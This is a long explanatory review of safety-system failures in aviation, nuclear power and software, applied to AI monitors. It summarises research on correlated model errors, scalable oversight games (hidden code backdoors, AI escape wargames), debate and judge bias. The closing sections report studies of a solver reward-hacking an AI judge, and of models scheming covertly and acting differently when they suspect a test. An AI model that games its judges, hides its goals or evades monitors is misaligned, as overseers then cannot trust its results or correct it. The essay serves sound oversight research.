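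Another approach is to test faster than real time, which works for software that runs rarely. If a program runs once a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing takes about 1.3 years. For flight control software, which runs ten or more times a second, testing takes over a million years.

Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either, because the engineer would have to show that the software versions don't fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If three versions are independent, at least two will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably still show no joint failures. An engineer who took that as proof of independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can't establish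 independence at the level aviation needs, although they can refute it.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argued that the requirements for critical software often exceed what anyone can demonstrate. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) describes the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically as "relatively modest". *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) still found that expensive analyses that claim accidents are very improbable are "so often wrong".

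Despite these limits, Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. Bishop questions whether software needs such extreme reliability in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, since something outside the software may prevent a failure from becoming an accident, and engineers can correct a fault once it appears.

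Bishop's point helps explain how flying became so safe without anyone proving its safety in advance. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, and most faults show up in incidents that crews can handle, which lets engineers fix the faults afterward. Engineers can't rely on this process for a safeguard against an AI catastrophe if the safeguard's first serious failure might leave no chance to fix it.

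AI monitors can be tested faster than aircraft equipment because a developer can run thousands of copies of an AI model, whereas Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a system. With thousands of copies, testing a claim of one failure in a million hours would take months. But somebody must decide whether the monitor was right each time, which is slow if the cases are hard, and the tests still have to resemble real use.

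### Whether complex systems must have accidents

Sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that operators can't follow, and they are tightly coupled, so trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. Perrow thought no organisation could manage both properties well, because complex interactions call for people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling calls for central control. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies his theory to AI.

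If he was right, a safeguard may make things worse by adding interactions. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island that gave conflicting readings and added to the confusion. They think an AI that only reports a malfunction may be safer than one that offers a misleading explanation of it.

Other researchers studied organisations that ran dangerous systems for long periods without major accidents. They put safety first, built in redundancy, encouraged staff to watch for small problems and trained constantly, often in simulators. They also seemed to escape Perrow's dilemma by having central leaders set the goals and the culture while people on the spot made the decisions.

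Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two theories by taking time into account. Given long enough, the weak points in several layers of defence will eventually line up, but this hardly matters if it takes far longer than the system will be in use. A good safety record can make this happen sooner, because people become complacent and gradually depart from procedures to save effort. An emergency may then require close teamwork that they can no longer manage.

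This is a plausible account of how safe organisations decline, but it is hard to test. Supporters of high-reliability theory can say that a careful organisation that has an accident had already stopped being careful, and Perrow's supporters can say that a complex system that hasn't had an accident will have one eventually. Accident rates are more useful for deciding whether to build something. Airliners are complex and tightly coupled, but most passengers accept the risk of a fatal accident once in several million flights. The same rate could be far too high for a system whose accidents might kill millions of people.

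AI agents have both of Perrow's properties to some degree. They can act faster than a person can follow, and people often can't tell why a model did what it did. An overseer AI adds a second system with the same properties. This is a reason to prefer monitors that can take few actions, and to let people slow down or isolate parts of a system. Doing so loosens the coupling, which gives people time to understand what went wrong.

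### The conditions behind the good records

Aviation and nuclear power didn't become safer through safeguards alone, and AI developers who copy the safeguards won't necessarily get the same results.

Designs in both industries change slowly. An aircraft type can stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one accident protects thousands of later flights. AI models change much faster. The models Ron and colleagues tested in 2026 include GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.4, and even a small change can alter how a model behaves. A monitor's record against one model is therefore weaker evidence of how it will perform against the next, and replacing the monitor's own model restarts the count of failure-free hours.

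Airlines and nuclear operators also have to report accidents, and they share information about many near misses. Official air accident investigators look for causes rather than someone to blame, which makes people more willing to talk. Some recent laws require AI developers to report serious incidents, but these requirements are much narrower. Williams and Yampolskiy found 92 incidents in a public database in 2021. Researchers can identify types of failure from such a collection, but they can't calculate a failure rate without knowing the number of uses.

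Independent regulators can keep an aircraft or a reactor out of service until its operator has made the case for its safety. In the United States and the European Union, a company doesn't need a comparable licence to release a general-purpose AI model. Governments could introduce such a requirement more easily than most of the other conditions behind the good safety records, but a regulator would still need evidence that current testing often can't provide.

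The physics is also well understood. Auto GCAS can calculate whether an aircraft will clear a mountain, and the mountain doesn't move. A monitor that looks for deception or dangerous plans in an AI agent can't calculate the danger this way, and the agent or its user may be trying to evade it. Simple guards such as a payment limit are closer to the aviation case, so the lessons of aviation probably transfer best to safeguards of that kind.

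## Accidents in which the safety system was a cause

Simple guards with good records can still cause accidents. In each of the six cases below, something meant to protect people contributed to the accident. Official investigators explained most of these accidents, and the company responsible explained one.

### The loose plate in Fermi 1

Fermi 1 was an experimental reactor near Detroit, cooled by liquid sodium that flowed up through the core. Its designers worried that molten fuel could collect at the bottom of the vessel and start an uncontrolled chain reaction. They put a cone there to spread the fuel, and late in the project they covered the cone with zirconium plates as an extra precaution.

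On 5 October 1966, while operators were slowly raising the power, a plate that had come loose blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core. Two of the 105 fuel assemblies partly melted. After seeing odd readings and hearing radiation alarms, the operators shut the reactor down by hand. Nobody was hurt. Engineers took about a year to identify the plate, then removed the others. The reactor ran again in 1970 and closed for good in 1972.

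The plates were passive and could not make a false intervention, but they still caused the kind of damage they were supposed to contain, because they were one more part that could break.

### Qantas Flight 72

If an aircraft's nose points too steeply into the oncoming air, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The flight computers on an Airbus A330 guard against this by pushing the nose down when the angle gets too high. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the official Australian investigation of Flight 72, explains how the computers decided which readings of the angle to believe:

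1. They compared readings from three separate data units, and normally used the average of units 1 and 2.
2. If unit 1 or 2 suddenly disagreed with the others, they ignored the new readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next readings as valid.

On 7 October 2008, over the Indian Ocean, unit 1 began to send brief false readings. One of them started the 1.2-second wait, and another arrived just as the wait ended. The true angle of attack was about 2.3 degrees and the false one was 50.6, so the flight computers used an average of about 26 and pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back at once, but for nearly two seconds his control had no effect. Almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

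The first computer's self-check detected a problem and transferred its task to a second computer. But the second computer processed the same false data in the same way, and less than three minutes later it pushed the nose down again, though less sharply.

The ATSB found that Airbus had introduced the flaw when it revised this part of the software after a problem in flight testing. Reviews, simulations and a formal safety assessment all missed it. Engineers had mostly tested for faults they already knew about, and nobody had seen a data unit produce repeated false readings like these. The investigators thought that systematically checking every type of input, especially when the software switched modes, would probably have found the problem.

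This was the only such accident in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. European guidance allowed up to 10⁻⁷ per hour for a failure that might seriously injure a few people, so the safeguard met its standard. Airbus still redesigned the software to remove the 1.2-second wait and, when a data unit gives inconsistent readings, to reject that unit for the rest of the flight.

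Until the new software was ready, Airbus told crews to switch off a faulty unit. On 27 December 2008 the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330. The crew switched the unit off after 28 seconds, and the aircraft flew on normally.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing created the 737 MAX by fitting larger engines to the 737, which changed how the aircraft handled. It added software called MCAS, which moved the tail to push the nose down. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) reports that MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose pointed too high. Other reports call it an anti-stall system. Either way, it was supposed to keep pilots away from a dangerous angle.

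The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018 the sensor in use on Lion Air Flight 610 was misaligned and read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots pulled it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the day before. They switched off the motor that MCAS used and landed safely. They had to work this out during the flight, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

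Boeing reminded pilots about the switches after the crash, but the MAX stayed in service. In March 2019 MCAS acted on false data again, on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The pilots switched off the motor, but the plane was going so fast that they couldn't move the tail back by hand. They turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

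Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including reliance on a single sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). The pilots also did not react as Boeing had expected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Boeing had assumed a crew would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, but the Lion Air crew were also dealing with several false warnings from the same sensor.

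*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how MCAS began as a minor function for rare situations. Boeing then expanded its power, judging each change acceptable at the time. One change let MCAS move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in a single activation, up from 0.6. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing also argued to regulators that the system had worked well on a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways.

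Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, and the United States let it fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and pilots can always overpower it.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon software looks for signs of an attack on a computer. It runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts early so it can catch malicious programs that start later. A crash in the kernel stops the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon new descriptions of suspicious behaviour so the company can respond to new attacks without replacing the program.

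CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the accident to a mismatch in a feature the company added in February 2024 to detect a certain type of attack. The feature's definition file listed 21 pieces of information for Falcon to check, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because every test and early update accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon never had to read it.

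On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Falcon security software an update that required a specific value for a 21st piece of information, which didn't exist. CrowdStrike's automatic checker approved the update because it wrongly assumed that there were 21 pieces. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, the computer crashed, and many machines crashed again every time they restarted. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, with serious disruption at hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in just over an hour, but somebody often had to repair each crashed machine by hand.

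The company corrected the mismatch and made Falcon check that a piece of information exists before reading it. It also began releasing these updates in stages and letting customers decide when to receive them. This account of the mistakes comes from the company itself, though it also hired two outside firms to review the software. The faulty update was a set of fixed rules, separate from Falcon's AI detection.

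### Chernobyl and Überlingen

In April 1986, staff at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine tested whether a turbine still spinning after a power cut could run the coolant pumps until the emergency generators started. The authorities delayed the test for hours to keep factories supplied with electricity and, as Kroll and colleagues recount, a late shift that did not recognise the danger ended up running it. The reactor was running at low, unstable power with too many control rods withdrawn. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the graphite ends of the rods displaced water as they moved in, which briefly strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core. The reactor exploded within seconds. Two workers died that night, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months. Expert advisers to the IAEA concluded in 1992 that the shutdown may well have been the decisive factor.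 Tests at another reactor of this type had revealed the rods' effect in 1983, but the designers hadn't fixed it. After the accident, engineers changed the rods and made them move faster.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. He was covering two workstations alone, and technicians had taken part of his warning system out of service. Just afterwards, collision-avoidance equipment told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed the equipment, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. German investigators blamed the controller's late reaction and the Russian crew's decision to descend, and also found that the rules on using the equipment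 were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow the equipment even if a controller contradicts it.

### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment on 27 student programs with John Knight, later developed STAMP, a method of accident analysis based on systems theory. It treats an accident as a loss of control instead of a chain of component failures. A controller, which can be a pilot, a computer or a regulator, gives instructions, receives feedback and relies on a model of what it controls. If the model is wrong, the controller can act correctly according to the model and still cause an accident.

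An analyst using this approach considers four ways in which a safeguard's action could be dangerous:

- The safeguard doesn't act when it should.
- It acts when it shouldn't.
- It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

The first two are misses and false interventions. Developers can easily overlook the last two if they count only correct and incorrect alarms. An AI monitor could correctly detect that an agent is misusing a database and still do damage by cutting the agent off halfway through a change.

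Leveson's best-known claim is that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. Überlingen comes close, since the equipment on both aircraft gave the right advice. Most of the other cases fit less well. The Qantas data unit and the Lion Air sensor were faulty, the Fermi plate came loose, and CrowdStrike's program lacked an ordinary check. Kroll and colleagues also use Chernobyl as an example, and write that investigators found no departure from procedure by the operators. The IAEA's advisers dropped several of the original accusations against the operators, but still found that the operators had run the reactor with more rods withdrawn than the rules allowed.

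The cases better support the weaker claim that a safeguard working as specified can turn a small fault elsewhere into an accident. Without MCAS, the bad sensor would have given the Lion Air pilots false warnings in an aircraft they could still fly. Testing MCAS against its specification would not have revealed this danger, because relying on the sensor was part of the specification.

AI developers can make the same mistake by testing a monitor and an agent separately. Suppose an agent shuts down an old server before starting its replacement, and a monitor blocks the start command because it looks unusual. The service is then down even though both systems worked as designed. Kroll and colleagues warn against relying on guard models and filters for safety in this way.

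### How organisations get used to danger

Engineers had found damage to the booster seals after several shuttle launches before Challenger's last flight. The shuttle returned each time, and the damage gradually came to seem acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People sincerely come to believe that something is safe because it hasn't caused a disaster yet, and this can happen without anyone breaking the rules or knowingly risking lives.

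Barkett and colleagues identify four things that encourage it: pressure to deliver, false assurance from past success, important information that never reaches the people who need it, and oversight that loses its independence. All four were present to some degree in the development of the 737 MAX. Boeing was in a hurry to compete with Airbus, pointed to the tanker's record, and didn't tell pilots about MCAS. Its own employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the US regulator.

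CrowdStrike also had false assurance. It wrote in its preliminary review that it had relied on tests from March, its automatic checker and earlier successful updates. But the earlier updates had never made Falcon read the 21st piece of information, so their success was no evidence that it could do so safely.

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies now have all four problems. For example, the companies treat good test results and uneventful releases as evidence that the next model is safe, and they write and enforce many of their own safety policies. The paper recommends that a company widen a release only when it has positive evidence of safety, and that the people who can stop a release not answer to the people who want to ship it. Kroll and colleagues add that appointing an official critic may achieve little unless the critic has independence, access to information and real influence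 over decisions.

This diagnosis is plausible but unproven, as Barkett and colleagues admit. A company that loosens a safety rule may be drifting towards disaster, or it may have learned that the rule was useless. They suggest checking whether companies tend to revise their policies after new safety findings or after moves by competitors. That would be informative, but the two influences could be hard to separate when both occur in the same month.

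### What the designs had in common

| Case | Authority of the safeguard | Independent inputs | Human override | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi 1 | None, a fixed part | None | Operators could shut down the reactor but not move the plate | One reactor, with power raised gradually |
| Chernobyl | Moved the control rods into the core | None, started by hand | Too late once the rods moved | No, and a known flaw remained |
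| Überlingen | Advice only | Signals between the two aircraft | Easy, and the Russian crew used it | In wide use for years |
| Qantas 72 | Strong but brief | Three, poorly combined | None for about two seconds | In service since the early 1990s |
| 737 MAX | Strong and repeated | One of two sensors | Possible, but pilots knew little about the system | Fleet kept flying after the first crash |
| CrowdStrike | Could crash the whole computer | Program and checker both relied on a faulty definition | Often by hand on each machine | None for this type of update |

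Limits on what the safety systems could do made a large difference. The Qantas protection could push the nose down only briefly. One part of it did not work at low speeds, and the other needed two seconds of high readings when the aircraft was below 500 feet. The ATSB therefore thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft. MCAS could start again each time the pilots corrected it, so its total effect had no such limit. Designers should limit what a safeguard can do over a whole incident as well as in each action.

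Extra inputs help only if the safeguard handles disagreement between them properly. Qantas 72 had three data units, two of which were working correctly, and a false reading still got through. The revised MCAS switches off when its sensors disagree, which is sensible because pilots can fly the MAX without it. A reactor's protection system should usually respond to disagreement by shutting the reactor down. For an AI monitor, the agent's own account of what it did is a single sensor. Server logs that the agent can't edit would be a second, but the designers would still have to decide what the monitor does when the two conflict.

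A human override works when people know about the safeguard, can tell that it is wrong and have time to act. The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash successfully overrode the safeguard, and so did the Qantas crew in December 2008, who had new instructions. The pilots of Flight 72 couldn't have done much in two seconds. At Überlingen the override contributed to the collision, because the crew would have survived if they had followed the equipment's instructions. Designers therefore need to decide in advance whose instruction takes priority, and tell everyone involved.

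An override can also become a way to blame the operator. Kroll and colleagues cite an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, even though the car's software had failed too and people are poor at supervising automation for long periods.

Staged release would have greatly limited the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty update. The update crashed computers almost immediately, so a trial on a few ordinary machines would probably have revealed the fault. If the company had started with 1% of the affected machines and then stopped, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staged release is much less effective against rare faults. At a rate of one accident in 28 million flight hours, a million-hour trial of the A330 would have had only about a 3.5% chance of revealing its flaw.

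In all four of the longer cases, a change or an addition introduced the problem. The Fermi plates were a late precaution, Airbus revised its software after a flight test, Boeing expanded MCAS during development, and CrowdStrike sent new rules to a program it had already tested. Engineers should therefore test a changed safeguard as thoroughly as a new one. For AI monitors, that includes changes to the instructions, the threshold or the underlying model, which a developer can make in minutes.

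### What accident reports leave out

These six cases are well known because they ended in accidents. Other safeguards with one sensor or no staged release may have worked for decades without anyone writing about them. Comparing the six cases can therefore suggest which features are dangerous, but not how much each one raises the risk. Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a warning sign look more obvious than it was at the time.

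There is also no count of the stalls that the A330's protection has prevented, or of the hospitals that Falcon saved from an attack before Falcon itself crashed their computers. A fair judgement of either safeguard must include those benefits. The accidents are good reasons to repair the safeguards, but they don't show that people would have been safer without the safeguards.

The most useful comparisons are between flights with the same fault but different outcomes. Flight 72's data unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006. The crew got false warnings for 30 minutes and switched the unit off. Maintenance staff tested it, found nothing wrong and left it in service. The ATSB thought this was reasonable, because faults in one of several backup units are common and this one had not affected the flight. If nobody had been hurt two years later, the first failure would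 probably have been recorded only in maintenance records.

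## Experiments on AI systems that judge or supervise other AI systems

With experiments, unlike accident reports, researchers can count every miss if they know the right answers. Most of the experiments below therefore use exam questions, programming puzzles and games, which are easy to mark, as stand-ins for dangerous behaviour.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Two AI models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. An overseer AI prevents harm only when it succeeds where the monitored system fails, so researchers need a measure that excludes the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

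Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On a four-option question, two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions on one public leaderboard, pairs of models matched 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

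Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors on both leaderboards. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, which they call CAPA:

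CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A CAPA score of 0 means two models agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 is the maximum. Chance agreement is how often two unconnected models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared would give the same answer. If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, then by chance both are right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is about 0.42. The full version also uses the probability each model gives every option, so two models that narrowly favour different answers still count as similar.

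Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

Better models agreed more in their errors on these tests, but part of the effect may come from the tests themselves. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so random choice is too low a baseline for agreement. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and when two models both give the right answer to a question with a wrong key, they are counted as sharing an error. Such cases make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors as the model improves.

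Neither measure gives the covariance needed to calculate how often a monitor and the system it monitors fail together. Kim's measure leaves out how often two models get the same question wrong, and CAPA mixes shared successes with shared mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which helps illustrate how shared judgement affects a set of safeguards. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms and unrelated rankings, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews, but in the simulation about 20% got none. Some of them may have deserved rejection by every firm, but an applicant whom one model underrated could not rely on the other firms' models to rank them independently.

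### Judges that favour models like themselves

Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models tend to give their own writing higher scores. One remedy is to use a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues tested this by having nine judge models grade the answers 39 models gave to 8,707 questions, without an answer key.

The judges favoured models that made similar mistakes to their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model was less accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%). The correlation between a model's marks and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84 across all the judges, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Accurate models deserve high marks and also tend to resemble a good judge, so Goel and colleagues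 allowed for accuracy. The correlation then fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

Kim and colleagues showed how an AI judge's own mistakes could distort its grading. They used one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. A wrong answer was marked correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low because it marked down correct answers to questions it had got wrong. This second error matters more for supervising stronger systems, because it could lead an overseer AI to intervene when the stronger system is right.

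This favouritism doesn't require loyalty between AI systems, and neither experiment tested whether judges deliberately shield other models. Telling a judge to be impartial probably wouldn't help much, because the judge's own answer contains the same mistake. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error separately for each pair of judge and model, using questions with known answers.

### Ratings for guards and attackers

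Differences between models are also useful in training. Goel and colleagues tested weak-to-strong generalisation with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, using the smaller model in each pair as the supervisor. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, surpassing the supervisors' 79.2%, and they gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes differed. However, the supervisors were weaker only in size, because they had already trained on each task and started out more accurate than the models they taught.

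Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an attacker, and rated the players with the Elo system from chess:

probability that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − guard's rating) / 400)).

Each model got one rating as a guard and another as an attacker in each game. A guard has a 50% chance of beating an attacker with an equal rating and about a 9% chance of beating one rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues then fitted lines relating these ratings to the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an attacker 400 points above the guard in general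 ability.

| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one player who is secretly against them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing at random, although it looks much better than the other figures. A more encouraging finding is that, on most of the question sets, stronger judges did better while stronger debaters gained no advantage.

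The code result is less alarming than it looks from the 10% figure. Stronger attackers did better mainly because their hidden faults worked more often, and their working faults were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. Even the strongest attackers did not clearly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest guards. The 10% is a projection from the fitted lines, which may be wrong.

The estimates also cover oversight in several steps, where a trusted model helps make a slightly stronger one trustworthy, which then oversees the next. Suppose a guard has a 400-point advantage over an attacker of equal general ability, and ratings rise point for point with ability. If the attacker is 400 points more able, the advantage is gone and the guard has a 50% chance of success. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed about 58% of the time. Four steps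 lower this to 52%, because every step is another chance to fail. If the guard has no advantage at equal ability, a single step is best, and it succeeds 9% of the time.

This calculation assumes that a successful step produces a guard people can trust, but winning a game doesn't show that a guard is trustworthy. Repeating the step also adds risk. If oversight of each new generation of AI had a 10% chance of failing permanently, the chance that people were still in control would fall below half after seven generations.

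The games are also simplified, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. The attackers misbehaved because they were instructed to. In Wargames, another AI model narrated the story and decided whether the escape had worked, so the attacker's success depended more on describing an escape convincingly than on being able to carry one out.

### Debates and critics

Earlier studies found that a debate between two AI systems helped the judge when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but helped less reliably when the judge could see everything.

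*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The study compared this judge with one that heard only from the proposer.

The critic helped judges in three of the five model pairings. Their scores rose by about 14 to 16 points, or by 7 in one pairing with a simpler prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100 that counts right and wrong answers equally. Misses, where a judge endorsed a wrong answer, fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false interventions, where a judge rejected a right one, hardly rose.

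In the other two pairings, adding a critic made no measurable difference. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the answer less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarise, which closely resembles the shirking that Sagan described among human guards. The two problems always occurred together, and five pairings are too few to tell which of them mattered. Extra rounds of argument after the first critique added nothing.

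*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate helps people, in experiments with 507 people and several AI judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about unfamiliar technologies, each with one true and one false answer.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | Statistically clear change |
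|---|---|---|---|
| People judging alone | 41% | 58% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% | Yes |

People who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one assigned answer, did not improve. This result supports debate, though perhaps less strongly than the paper's title suggests. The people in the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of their gain may be a return towards chance. Afterwards they still got more than 40% of the questions wrong. Most of the AI judges already knew most of the answers, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy but could still mislead them on many questions.

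Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges. Combining people's votes after a debate, with more weight given to confident voters, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement. When the panel was three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach agreement, discussion lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Outnumbered copies switched from the right answer to the wrong one more often than from the wrong answer to the right one.

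In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. This fits the findings on shared errors, but the judges also had different personas, so the use of different models may not explain all of the gain. Increasing the panel size from three judges to seven did not clearly change accuracy.

### People who trust the model too much

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI model did better than either the model or the people alone. That result encouraged a lot of later work. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and suggested that the improvement may have come simply from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers on the rest. On factual questions, people who talked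 with the model for longer were less likely to be right.

If that explanation is correct, the benefit will shrink as models improve, because there will be fewer questions where the person knows something the model doesn't, and a supervisor who can only defer to the model can't catch its mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with a version of GPT-4, and told participants that the model was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people answered questions on which the model was 75% accurate. Reading arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but not overall. In the second, people could check the model's answers online, and some also got the model's advice on how to do so. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, including the wrong ones, so the research would have counted as a success under a monitoring scheme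 that relies on a person's confidence.

### Training a model to please an AI judge

An AI judge can damage the model it supervises when developers use the judge's ratings to train that model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows this with maths problems. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family wrote solutions, and a smaller model, which did not change during training, judged them.

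The solver got better at maths at first, but then learned to win the judge's approval without being right. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Someone who watched only the judge's verdicts would have thought training was going well.

The researchers then added a critic that earned whatever reward the solver lost. The judge stayed about as good at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the solver kept its gains for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers instead of a judge. The two-point improvement matters less than avoiding the later collapse in accuracy.

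In early trials, the critic exploited the judge's bias toward long arguments and won almost every time, until the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. The limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training without such restrictions will probably teach models to exploit the judge. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic still learned to mislead the judge.

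When Kenton and colleagues made the judge weaker, the solver began to exploit it sooner. Letting the solver reply to the critic largely offset this. Elasky's team had found that extra rounds did not help, but they judged finished answers and did no training, so the two results don't conflict. The critic paired with the weaker judge also reported errors that didn't exist, and training did not stop this.

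### Safety training and awareness of tests

Safety training can also make a fault harder to see. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. The researchers looked for covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting.

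Across 26 kinds of test, with more than 180 scenarios, the training reduced the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The tests differed from the training examples, so the models had not simply memorised the right responses. The training also largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had given it, though further probing found some misbehaviour.

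However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased the amount of this reasoning and more common when they reduced it, so they couldn't rule out that test awareness explained part of the improvement.

Tests could overstate how much training improves a model's behaviour if training also makes the model better at recognising tests. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the situations it thinks are real and never in those it thinks are tests. Before training, it recognises 20% of tests, so the measured rate of covert action is 8%. If training only raised recognition to 90%, the measured rate would fall to 1%, but the model's behaviour in real use would not change.

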